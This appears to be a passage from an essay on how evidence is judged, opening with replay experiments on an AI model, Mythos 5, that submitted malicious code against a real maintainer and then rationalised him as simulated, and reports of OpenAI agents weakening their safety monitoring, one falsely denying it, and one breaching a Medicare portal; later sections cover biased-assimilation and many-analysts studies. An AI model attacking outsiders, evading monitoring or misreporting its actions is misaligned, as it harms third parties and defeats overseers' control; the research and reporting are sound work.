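Replay means running an AI system again in a recorded situation with one feature changed, to see whether its behavior changes. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the model occasionally writes a summary of its work and continues from that. Researchers can restart the model from this summary as often as they like.

Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change. The summary called real people "personas", so they replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A second AI system with no internet access made up plausible results for the model's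 commands, so the model's actions could not affect anyone. They ran this 25 times with no clarifications, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

When the summary included about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its rate of attack did not fall. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. If it had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was fictional, it should have stopped at least some of the time, so this result is strong evidence against an innocent factual mistake.

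The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They call those three attacks concerning, and they are, but the 22 runs without an attack matter as much to the argument about blame. One of the 16 earlier clarifications had said that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and it had no effect, whereas the direct order stopped most of the attacks. This partly supports Willison's side, since a similar order at the outset might have prevented the incident. It does little to reassure people who worry about the model's disposition, because they want a system that leaves strangers alone without being told to.

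### Reasons that all pointed one way

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave bad reasons. The most common, in about nine answers out of ten, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the computer's clock gave the year as 2026, which was correct. A third was that the maintainer could not be a stranger because no responsible tester would make an agent attack one, which assumes that the test required the attack.

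Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model in the comparison, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain the invalid reasoning. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning". It closely resembles Kunda's account, because the model produced an apparent case for the conclusion that let it continue. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help a model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supports them, but say their evidence for this is indirect.

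The researchers' best evidence comes from the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, in which they asked Mythos 5 the same questions after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers also had another model judge only the results that the agent had seen. Those results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, neutral in 6, and evidence for a link in 1. A Bayesian reasoner's confidence would not grow steadily while the evidence pointed the other way. One weakness is that the judging model, Claude Opus 5, comes from the same company as Mythos 5 and was itself under test.

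### What replay can and can't settle

Inquiries into human error can't replay a decision. Investigators of the Minab strike could ask the target's last reviewer whether a newer photograph would have changed the decision, but they can't rerun that person's review with the photograph included. Replaying an AI agent's decision comes much closer to observing both of the outcomes in Holland's formula. It also casts doubt on interviews, which human inquiries depend on. Someone who had only questioned Mythos 5 would have heard that the attack was wrong, and would have predicted the model's behavior badly.

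However, these replays began in the middle of an attack, so they show whether a model will continue one, not whether it would start one. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended on the question's wording, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

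The researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether models would start such attacks on their own, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason stated in its chain of thought.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
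| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The 60% figure makes it hard to attribute the whole July incident to one faulty task. GPT-5.5's result of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, since the model mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult.

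These figures, like the replays, can be distorted in either direction if a model suspects that the situation isn't real. A model that thinks the targets are fake may attack more freely than it would in real use, while one that thinks researchers are testing its alignment may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main replay analysis because they couldn't interpret its behavior. The maintainer in a replay is simulated, so a model can correctly conclude that the situation isn't real through the same bad reasoning that led to the attack in July.

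### Better training or better guessing

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both reviews found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether the newer Anthropic models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Here the disagreement does follow the parties' interests, since a company would like credit for its training.

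Suppose a model attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If its successor suspects a test in 90% of runs, the measured rate drops to 6% even if its disposition hasn't changed. By the same arithmetic, for awareness alone to explain the whole drop to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, the model would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs, though it may do so without writing it down.

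Mythos 5.1 did worse in other tests. It was one of the models that often continued the July attack in the replays. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The institute's and the company's percentages don't conflict, because they used different scenarios and counted different things. Together, the results suggest a real improvement, but a smaller one than the fall from 60% to 0.3%.

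### OpenAI's reports and the Medicare breach

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had described 19 cases of failures by its own agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a brief independent investigation of one incident, an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack the same month.

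On October 20, OpenAI described two cases that are harder to classify. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agent was too determined to finish its job, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

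Over-persistence would explain the forbidden step better than the false account of it, since an agent that honestly thought it had permission would have had nothing to hide. But an agent can also give a false account because its summary of earlier work left something out. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could replay the session and ask the agent about harmless steps as well as the forbidden one. If it misreported both equally often, a poor record would be the more likely cause. If it misreported only the forbidden step, "benign" would be difficult to defend. The Mythos 5 replays are another reason for caution about the word, since the institute attributed the attack on the maintainer to an agent's determination to finish a task.

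The dispute over another OpenAI incident is about how serious it was. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These judgments are consistent because they use different outcome measures. Someone who counts the damage will rate the breach as small, while someone who asks whether an agent entered a government system without permission, and how long the government went without knowing, will rate it as grave. New incident-reporting laws aim to prevent delays like this three-month one. People divide over the UK incident in the same way, because the malicious code did no known harm but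 the institute still treated the attempt as a serious failure.

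## Experiments on how readers take in contrary evidence

In the disputes over Patriot, policing software and other systems, people chose what to read, so it is hard to tell how the two sides would have reacted to the same evidence. To test this, psychologists and political scientists recruit people with known opinions, give both sides the same material, and measure each side's opinions afterwards. Most of these experiments deal with American political questions such as the death penalty, and very few deal with AI.

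### Two invented studies of the death penalty

The classic experiment comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and invited back 48 who had strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half of them for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. One compared murder rates before and after states adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighboring states with and without it. For each student, one study found that the death penalty deterred murder and the other found the opposite. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so students' preference for a method could not explain why they favored a result.

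For each study, students first saw a card giving only the result. They then read about the method, other researchers' criticisms and the replies, and rated how well done and how convincing the study was, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment decades later, and the online appendix to their paper reprints the original averages:

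| Rating | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Well done: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Well done: study finding the opposite | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| Convincing: study finding the opposite | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Biased assimilation means rating evidence as stronger when it agrees with one's own view. In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how this happens. People in their experiments spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker.

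Lord and his co-authors also claimed that reading the same mixed evidence pushed the two camps further apart, an effect called attitude polarization. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favor of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

This effect appeared only after the students had read the details of the studies. After seeing only the result card for the study that found no deterrence, supporters said it had moved them 0.7 points against the death penalty. Once they had read the method and the criticisms, they said the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favor. The students seem to have used these details, which scientists publish so that readers can judge a study properly, to find reasons for dismissing it.

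### Did the two camps really move apart?

The claim about polarization has two weaknesses. First, the students estimated their own change of opinion, and someone who has just written an essay attacking a study may feel surer than before without holding a different view. Second, although Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in a series of follow-up experiments, along with polarization in the changes people reported, no replication that compared opinions measured before and after the reading has found the camps moving apart, according to Guess and Coppock's appendix. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that real polarization does happen to individuals, but not often. Some apparent cases are people who began with no opinion and then formed a moderate one.

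The other weakness is the lack of a control group. Every student read one study on each side, so nobody knows how their answers would have changed if they had read something else.

Guess and Coppock fixed both problems in three experiments that randomly assigned people to different evidence. They ran the first on a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando. Some participants saw charts from an invented study linking strict gun laws to less gun violence, some saw charts linking them to more, and some saw neither. The charts barely affected a combined measure of policy preferences. But on the simpler question of whether gun laws should be stricter, the charts linking strict laws to more violence cut support by 7 or 8 percentage points among people who had been in favor. If contrary evidence strengthened people's existing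 views, support in that group should have risen.

In the second experiment, people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Compared with watching one video on each side, watching two in favor of raising it increased the hourly minimum that supporters wanted by $1.40 and the minimum that opponents wanted by $0.60. Watching two against raising it lowered those amounts by $1.70 and $0.70.

The third experiment reused the death penalty materials and added inconclusive studies. It had 686 participants, according to *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, which corrects several figures without changing the conclusions. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, people who read two studies finding deterrence ended about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence than those who read two finding the opposite. Support for the death penalty changed less, by about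 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence, and 11 were statistically significant. These effects are averages, so some individuals may have moved in the opposite direction.

### Disliking a study without ignoring it

In the third experiment, 118 people read one study on each side, as the Stanford students had, and their ratings were just as biased. Supporters rated the quality of the study that found deterrence 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents rated it 2.8 points lower. Both groups also reported that their views had become more extreme.

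When their beliefs were measured, supporters and opponents who had read the mixed pair both believed in deterrence about 0.3 points more than people who had read two inconclusive studies. The margin of error allows for a small divergence between the camps, of about 0.4 points, but there is no sign of the one that people described.

This is surprising because, if people's ratings showed how much weight they gave each study, the mixed pair should have driven the camps apart. Suppose readers give a welcome study a likelihood ratio of 3 and an unwelcome one a ratio of 1.5. A single unwelcome study would still move them towards its conclusion. But after one study on each side, a supporter's odds that the death penalty deters murder would double (3 ÷ 1.5), while an opponent's would halve. It seems more likely that the ratings partly express dislike, and that people learn from studies they complain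 about. If so, a critic who calls an audit shoddy may still have been influenced by it.

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues from many such experiments that opposing groups usually respond to information in the same direction and by similar amounts. The effects are small, typically around five percentage points, and only a third to a half of that remains after ten days. Groups that start far apart therefore stay far apart, even though both have learned something. Coppock makes an exception for information about which party supports a policy, because it can push Republicans and Democrats in opposite directions.

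### A table with a right answer

There is no correct rating for an invented study, so these experiments can't show which camp judged it badly. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked 1,111 American adults a question that did have a correct answer. Some saw results from a trial of a skin cream. Others saw the same numbers relabeled as results from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns in public. One version looked like this:

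| | Crime fell | Crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Some participants saw a table in which crime fell in 75% of the cities with a ban (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without one (107 of 128), so the cities with a ban did worse. A reader who looked only at the 223 could wrongly conclude that the ban worked. Other participants saw the same table with the column headings swapped, which made the ban look effective.

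People who were good with numbers were more likely to read a table about a skin cream correctly. On a table about a gun ban, liberals did better when the right answer favored the ban, and conservatives did better when it didn't. People who were good with numbers were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, compared with about 25 points for people who were worse with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when their first impression is unwelcome. This would be a problem for technical reviews, since most of the people who write them are numerate.

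Attempts to replicate the result have supported the politically slanted reading of the table more consistently than the claim that numeracy makes it worse. Nurse and Grant found a similar pattern to the original among Australians reading about climate change. Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found that politics affected people's answers, but not that numeracy increased the effect. Connor and colleagues, using immigration policy in Western Europe, also found politically slanted answers without greater polarization among the numerate. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not confirm the role of numeracy either, and Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample.

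Even the slanted reading may not come from wanting a particular answer. A cashier who gets a total of $4,000 for a bag of groceries will add it up again because the total is surprising. Someone who sincerely believes that gun bans don't work may recheck the 223 for the same reason. But participants only had to say what the numbers in the table showed, so anyone who got it wrong had made a mistake, whatever the cause.

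### Deeply held views and insults

People may accept contrary evidence only on subjects they don't care much about. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested this by asking each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments for and against that position. In the first experiment, participants rated their certainty at 97 out of 100 on average before reading the arguments.

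About 25% of participants' responses to opposing arguments were dismissive, compared with 9% of their responses to supporting ones. Yet in the first two experiments, opposing arguments did not harden participants' positions, even when the researchers told them not to worry about accuracy. In the third, a passionate but civil rebuttal weakened participants' agreement with their own position by half a point on a seven-point scale.

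Velez and Liu then had the model write hostile arguments that attacked what the participant had said. They also added new measures, because people who had already given the highest possible answer on the old ones couldn't register a more extreme view. Hostile arguments made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position, by 0.18 points in the fourth experiment and 0.20 in the fifth. They also made people more willing to defend it publicly in the fourth experiment but not in the fifth.

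The fifth experiment also included civil arguments, which did not significantly increase people's willingness to bear costs. Velez and Liu conclude that hostile arguments were "uniquely polarizing", but they are comparing a significant result with a non-significant one, as some readers of the Los Angeles policing trial did. The estimates were 0.09 for civil arguments and 0.20 for hostile ones, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the difference could be chance. There is better evidence that hostility stops an argument from working, because civil arguments made people less ready to defend their position and hostile ones did not.

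Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, varied the evidence and the hostility of the context separately. In the first of two experiments, Democrats and Republicans read either strong or weak evidence about whether Obamacare, the 2010 health care law, was raising or lowering costs. Both parties moved towards the evidence they read, and the gap between their attitudes to the law narrowed by about 4 percentage points on average. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence but was no more divisive. People also forgot welcome facts as quickly as unwelcome ones.

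The second experiment had 4,506 participants. Some first wrote about what dissatisfied them in their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred their party and disliked the other. Participants then read either a civil version of the evidence or one with insults added, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

| Setting | Effect of welcome evidence | Effect of unwelcome evidence |
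|---|---|---|
| Civil message, after criticizing one's own party | 4 points | 6 points |
| Insults, or after criticizing the other party, or both | 7 points | 3 points |

In the hostile settings, the same message pushed the parties about 5 points further apart. On average, people still moved towards unwelcome evidence, but they moved further towards welcome evidence. Two camps can therefore polarize without either rejecting the facts outright, and an experiment that tests only whether people move away from the evidence would miss this polarization.

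### How honest readers can stay apart

A reader can dismiss a study without being biased, as the statistician did with the sepsis vendor's report. Kim repeats an example from Lord and his co-authors of a cancer specialist who knows too much to trust a news story about a herbal cure. Values can also lead an unbiased reader to reject an argument. A gun-control supporter who hears that handgun accidents kill few young children may be unmoved because they find any such death unacceptable, not because they want to protect a party's position.

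Jern and colleagues showed one way that honest readers' beliefs can diverge, and economists have described two more ways that disagreement can last or grow. In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019) modeled readers who interpret each ambiguous piece of evidence in light of what they already believe and then remember only the interpretation.

Suppose a hospital receives six reports about its sepsis software: one clearly good, one clearly bad, and four ambiguous. An ambiguous report might describe a patient who recovered after a nurse ignored an alert, which could mean either that the alert was false or that the patient was lucky. The good report doubles the odds that the software works, the bad one halves them, and the ambiguous ones should leave them unchanged. A doctor who starts out 80% confident that the software works and a statistician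 who starts out 20% confident should therefore both finish where they began.

But suppose each of them decides whether the ambiguous cases were good or bad, then forgets that they were unclear. The doctor now remembers five good reports and one bad one, so his or her odds rise from 4 to 1 to 64 to 1, or more than 98%. The statistician remembers one good report and five bad ones, and his or her probability falls below 2%. Readers can reasonably use their other beliefs to interpret an unclear case, but they make a mistake if they later count that interpretation as new evidence for the same beliefs. The readers Fryer and colleagues describe are honest, but they are not ideal Bayesians, because their memories lose information. In an online experiment with summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, the three economists found that people's interpretations depended on their prior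 beliefs.

*Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models readers who remember everything and follow Bayes' rule perfectly, but are unsure how the evidence comes about. These readers can still end up disagreeing.

Suppose nurses send in a hundred reports on the software, and 60 are favorable. If the doctor and the statistician both knew that software that works gets 60% favorable reports and software that doesn't gets 40%, these reports would multiply the odds that it works by more than 3,000. Even the statistician would then be more than 99% sure that it works. But they may not know why nurses write in. Software that works might get only 60% because nurses mostly report problems, and useless software might get as much as 60% because managers encourage praise.

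In that case, the first few hundred reports establish that the rate is about 60%, and thousands more only confirm it. The readers still have to judge how likely that rate is if the software works, compared with if it doesn't. If the doctor thinks it is three times as likely and the statistician thinks it is a third as likely, the doctor ends up about 92% confident that the software works and the statistician about 8%, and further reports won't bring them closer. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of uncertainty about how evidence is produced can leave a large permanent disagreement. Meta's quarterly figures on harmful content may be a real example. If people can't agree on how the company's labeling affects a low figure, another ten years of data would not settle what it means.

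### Telling the explanations apart

These models and motivated reasoning can all produce the same two stubborn camps. But they predict different responses when a researcher changes one feature of the situation:

| What the researcher changes | If readers forget what was ambiguous | If readers are unsure how the evidence arises | If readers want a particular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has them reread all the original reports together before judging | Gap shrinks | Gap stays | Gap mostly stays |
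| Shows them how often each kind of report would appear if the system did not work | Gap mostly stays | Gap shrinks | They look for reasons to reject the figures |
| Gives a random half of them a reason to want one answer | No effect | No effect | Gap grows in that half |

Kim's second experiment comes closest to the last row. Kim randomly assigned who wrote about disliking the other party, so on average the groups had the same knowledge and values beforehand. Among Republicans who had written about their own party's faults, civil evidence in favor of Obamacare raised support for the law by 6 points. The same text had no effect among those who had written about the Democrats' faults. Kim also simulated how unbiased Bayesians would respond to unwelcome evidence. People's responses closely matched the simulation in the civil setting but not in the hostile ones.

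This is the strongest evidence here that motives matter, though it isn't conclusive. Writing about the other party's faults may also remind people of honest reasons to distrust claims that help it. An insulting author may also be less trustworthy, so discounting the insulting version could be sensible. And people weren't told in the exercise to want any particular answer about health costs.

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had some participants ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced biased assimilation more than telling people to be fair and unbiased did. A specialist with good grounds for doubting herbal cures could answer the question honestly and still doubt them. The change in participants' ratings therefore suggests that part of their bias was carelessness they would have wanted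 to correct.

### From the death penalty to AI audits

Very few experiments seem to have given supporters and critics of an AI system the same audit or incident report. In Plous's 1991 study, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a breakdown, which is closer to an AI incident than the evidence used in the death penalty studies. Researchers have often tested whether people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, but those tests don't show whether the same report divides people who already disagree.

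People tend to rate evidence as weaker when it contradicts their beliefs, and they probably do the same with evidence about AI. Researchers found this bias among students in the 1970s and online participants in the 2010s, and on dozens of issues that people chose for themselves. Waymo's admirers are therefore likely to find more flaws than its critics do in a study that makes its cars look dangerous.

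Reviewers of AI might not move towards unwelcome evidence as participants in these experiments did. Most participants were members of the public who read a page or two and had no reputation to protect. One of Coppock's experiments involved 518 people who worked in or around policymaking, including congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. An article proposing a flat tax raised support by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale among the Republicans and 0.3 among the Democrats, though the Democrats' increase could be due to chance. Even these professionals had not spent years publicly defending a position on the flat tax, as Postol and the Army had on Patriot.

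Participants also had to read what the researchers gave them, while someone following a real dispute can skip the other side's report. Real disputes are often hostile, too. If Kim's results apply to them, a critic's audit that insults the company's engineers will persuade fewer of the company's supporters than the same audit without the insults.

The death penalty results also suggest that an audit could change what people believe about a system without changing whether they support it. Studies of deterrence moved opponents' beliefs by about a point but their support for the death penalty by only about 0.2 points. Similarly, a good trial might convince a critic of predictive policing that the software prevents burglaries, but the critic might still oppose it because of its effect on Black neighborhoods.

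The largest difference is that the invented death penalty studies appeared to come from academics with nothing to gain, whereas evidence about a deployed AI system often comes from the company that sells it. Experiments with neutral sources can't show how much of the distrust of company evidence is motivated by the conclusion readers want. A researcher could learn more by giving supporters and critics a crash study, attributing it at random to the carmaker or a regulator, and varying whether the results favor the cars. A reader who distrusts the carmaker only because of its interest in the answer should accept the regulator's version whatever the results. If a reader rejects the regulator's version only when the results favor the cars, they must have some other reason for rejecting it.

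## Experiments on analysts given the same data

In the death penalty and gun law experiments, people read finished studies. Reviewers of a deployed system usually analyze the data themselves, so they have to decide which cases to include, how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for. To find out how much such decisions matter, researchers run many-analysts studies, giving independent teams the same dataset and question. Any spread in the answers then comes from the teams' own choices and mistakes.

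*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which 29 teams used the same soccer records to test whether referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites a finance experiment with 164 teams, in which the spread between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within any single analysis. A published margin of error covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. If the spread between teams is equally large, a margin that covers both is about 40% wider than the published one.

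### One question, 1,253 answers

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke ran a many-analysts study on a more political question, whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. They recruited 158 researchers in 71 teams. The data came from an international survey on whether the government should be responsible for things like jobs, health care and housing. Each team reproduced an earlier study that had found no link, then extended it with more years of data in whatever way the team thought best.

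The teams together reported 1,253 statistical models, and no two teams made the same major decisions. In the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026), Borjas and Breznau report how much the teams estimated support for social programs changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The middle 80% of the estimates range from a fall of 7.1 points to a rise of 5.2.

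Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain this spread. George Borjas, a Harvard economist, then noticed in their public data that the estimates seemed to follow the researchers' views on immigration. Dolan (2026) reports in *158 scientists used the same data, but their politics predicted the results* that Breznau suspected a fluke but changed his mind after he and Borjas tested the pattern in 883 different models.

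### Did the teams' politics shape their estimates?

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, classified teams by whether their members had said, before they began, that immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. They classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. A team counted as pro-immigration if more than half its members held strongly favorable views. One member with strongly unfavorable views was usually enough to make a team anti-immigration, because so few researchers held such views.

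On average, pro-immigration teams estimated that a one-point rise in immigration increases support for social programs by 1.4 points, and anti-immigration teams estimated that it reduces support by 1.9. After Borjas and Breznau weighted the teams equally and adjusted for their academic disciplines, experience and size, the gap between the two groups' estimates was 8.5 points.

They argue that the original analysis missed this because it also adjusted for the methods each team used. If politics affects the results by affecting the choice of method, that adjustment hides the effect. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human similarly hid the effect of the choice of speed, because it started both drivers at 17 mph.

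| What Borjas and Breznau adjusted for | Gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 points | −1 to 11 |
| Main analysis | 8.5 points | 2 to 15 |
| Main analysis, but only the lead author's discipline | 6.8 points | 1 to 12 |
| Main analysis, but every combination of disciplines | 8.0 points | 2 to 14 |

Borjas and Breznau traced much of the gap to five decisions. Teams had to choose whether to combine the survey questions into one score, whether to measure immigrants already in a country or new arrivals, whether to use a model that allows for differences between countries and years, whether to include every country, and whether to use the 2016 survey. The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average estimate for each and found that pro-immigration teams tended to choose combinations with higher averages.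 By their calculation, this tendency accounts for 68% of the 8.5-point gap.

That percentage may be too high. With 58 combinations and 71 teams, some combinations probably came from only one or two teams. When only one team used a combination, its average is that team's average, so the five choices will seem to explain the team's result perfectly even if something else produced it.

The researchers had also said beforehand whether they believed that immigration reduces support for social programs. This belief was almost unrelated to their views on immigration law and didn't significantly predict their estimates. If the 8.5-point gap is real, it therefore looks more like an effect of what researchers wanted than of what they expected, a distinction that studies of bias can rarely make.

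It is less clear which answer a supporter of immigration would want. One reader who commented on *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post about the dispute, pointed out that some libertarians favor immigration because it might weaken support for welfare programs. Probably few of the participants thought this way, since most were sociologists and political scientists, but nobody asked them about it.

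Other participants had also graded each team's methods without seeing its results or knowing who was on the team. Moderate teams got the best grades and pro-immigration teams the worst. Borjas and Breznau take this as a sign that ideology lowers the quality of research, but they acknowledge that the graders may simply have preferred conventional methods, which tended to reproduce the earlier finding of no link.

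### Four teams that didn't count

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl reproduced these numbers in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), but concluded that the result depends on a coding error. They found that the way Borjas and Breznau coded academic disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, and that these estimates contradict the link with ideology. With the four teams included, the effect is no longer statistically significant. It also disappears with the original study's outcome measure and weights.

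Adjusting for discipline means comparing each team with others from the same discipline, so the estimates of a team that is alone in its discipline don't affect the comparison between pro- and anti-immigration teams. This is easy to miss because the published tables still list all 1,253 estimates.

Auspurg and Brüderl also object that the raw link between ideology and results is weak and becomes significant only after adjusting for discipline. Such an adjustment can reveal a real link that the raw averages hide. Suppose eight of ten sociology teams are pro-immigration and eight of ten economics teams are anti-immigration. The pro-immigration sociologists estimate 0 and the anti-immigration ones −6, while the pro-immigration economists estimate +10 and the anti-immigration ones +4. Pro-immigration teams are 6 points higher in both disciplines, but both political groups average +2 overall.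 Adjusting for discipline would correctly reveal the 6-point difference. But this pattern is rare, and in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, Auspurg and Brüderl say that the original paper doesn't explain why discipline would mask the effect. With only nine anti-immigration teams spread over several disciplines, a few of them can determine the result.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error is "simply false" and that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. "Error" does seem too strong for categories that they had described in their supplement. They had also checked two other ways of coding disciplines. Using every combination of disciplines offers little reassurance, because more categories should leave more teams alone in a category. Using only the lead author's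 discipline gives fewer categories and still produced a gap of 6.8 points, which counts in their favor unless some of the four teams were also alone in their lead author's discipline.

Both sides cite the number of models they ran. Borjas and Breznau found an effect in 88% of their 883 models, using a lenient threshold for significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found a significant effect in only three, all of them the original analysis or close variants of it. But each side chose which models to run, and hundreds of models that share a questionable choice are no more reliable than one. The two sets seem to differ mainly in how they treat disciplines, and a reader would learn more from examining that choice than from counting models.

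For now, the experiment is good evidence that researchers' choices can reverse an answer, but weak evidence that politics drives those choices. The reanalysis doesn't show that politics has no effect, because with nine anti-immigration teams a moderate effect could easily fail to reach significance, as a real fall in crime could have in Philadelphia. Borjas and Breznau had called their evidence exploratory because the experiment wasn't designed to test for ideological bias. No correction from the journal had turned up by early December 2026.

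### How commentators took the two papers

Readers of Borjas and Breznau's paper have themselves reached opposite verdicts on the same record. Selterman (2026), in *Scientists Are People*, called the study further evidence for the importance of viewpoint diversity. The piece was published by Heterodox Academy, a group that campaigns for a wider range of opinion in universities. Selterman described the study as a project the two had set up to test for political bias, which would have made the result stronger evidence than it is. Hess, in *Do Campus Monocultures Create Groupthink?*, used it to argue that a left-leaning academy produces slanted research.

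Critics of Borjas were just as quick to accept the reanalysis. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* called the original paper "a goner". Smith (2026), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Cite George Borjas*, wrote that the result disappears when "one simple coding error" is fixed, and linked the error to other mistakes in Borjas's work that made immigration look worse. Smith had been making that criticism for years. An author's record is a fair reason to check a paper more carefully, but it can't show whether four teams belong in a comparison. Borjas's record is also a poor guide to this paper, because Breznau had initially doubted the result and had to contradict his own earlier conclusion to accept it.

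In another version of their reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) use a similar argument against their critics. They take it as a sign of bias that Auspurg and Brüderl have published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one. If half of all studies were fragile, ten chosen at random would all fail only about one time in a thousand. But people who check others' work choose results that look doubtful, so a long run of failures is much less surprising.

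The statistician Andrew Gelman did not clearly take either side. In *The new rule in economics*, a blog post about all three papers, he mocked Borjas and Breznau for starring results when chance alone would produce one at least as strong up to 10% of the time, and for raising that limit to 20% in their reply. Economists answered in the comments that 10% is normal in their field, though one called 20% "hilarious and brazen". Gelman also wrote that a result short of the usual threshold is still some evidence, and that Borjas and Breznau should say openly that their data are noisy. His criticism of the stars doesn't apply to the 8.5-point gap, which would pass the usual 5% test as originally calculated.

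### AI agents as analysts

Borjas and Breznau could see which models each team submitted, but not which ones it had tried and discarded. AI agents leave a record of both. They are also cheap enough to run hundreds of times, so researchers can change one thing about the analyst and keep everything else the same.

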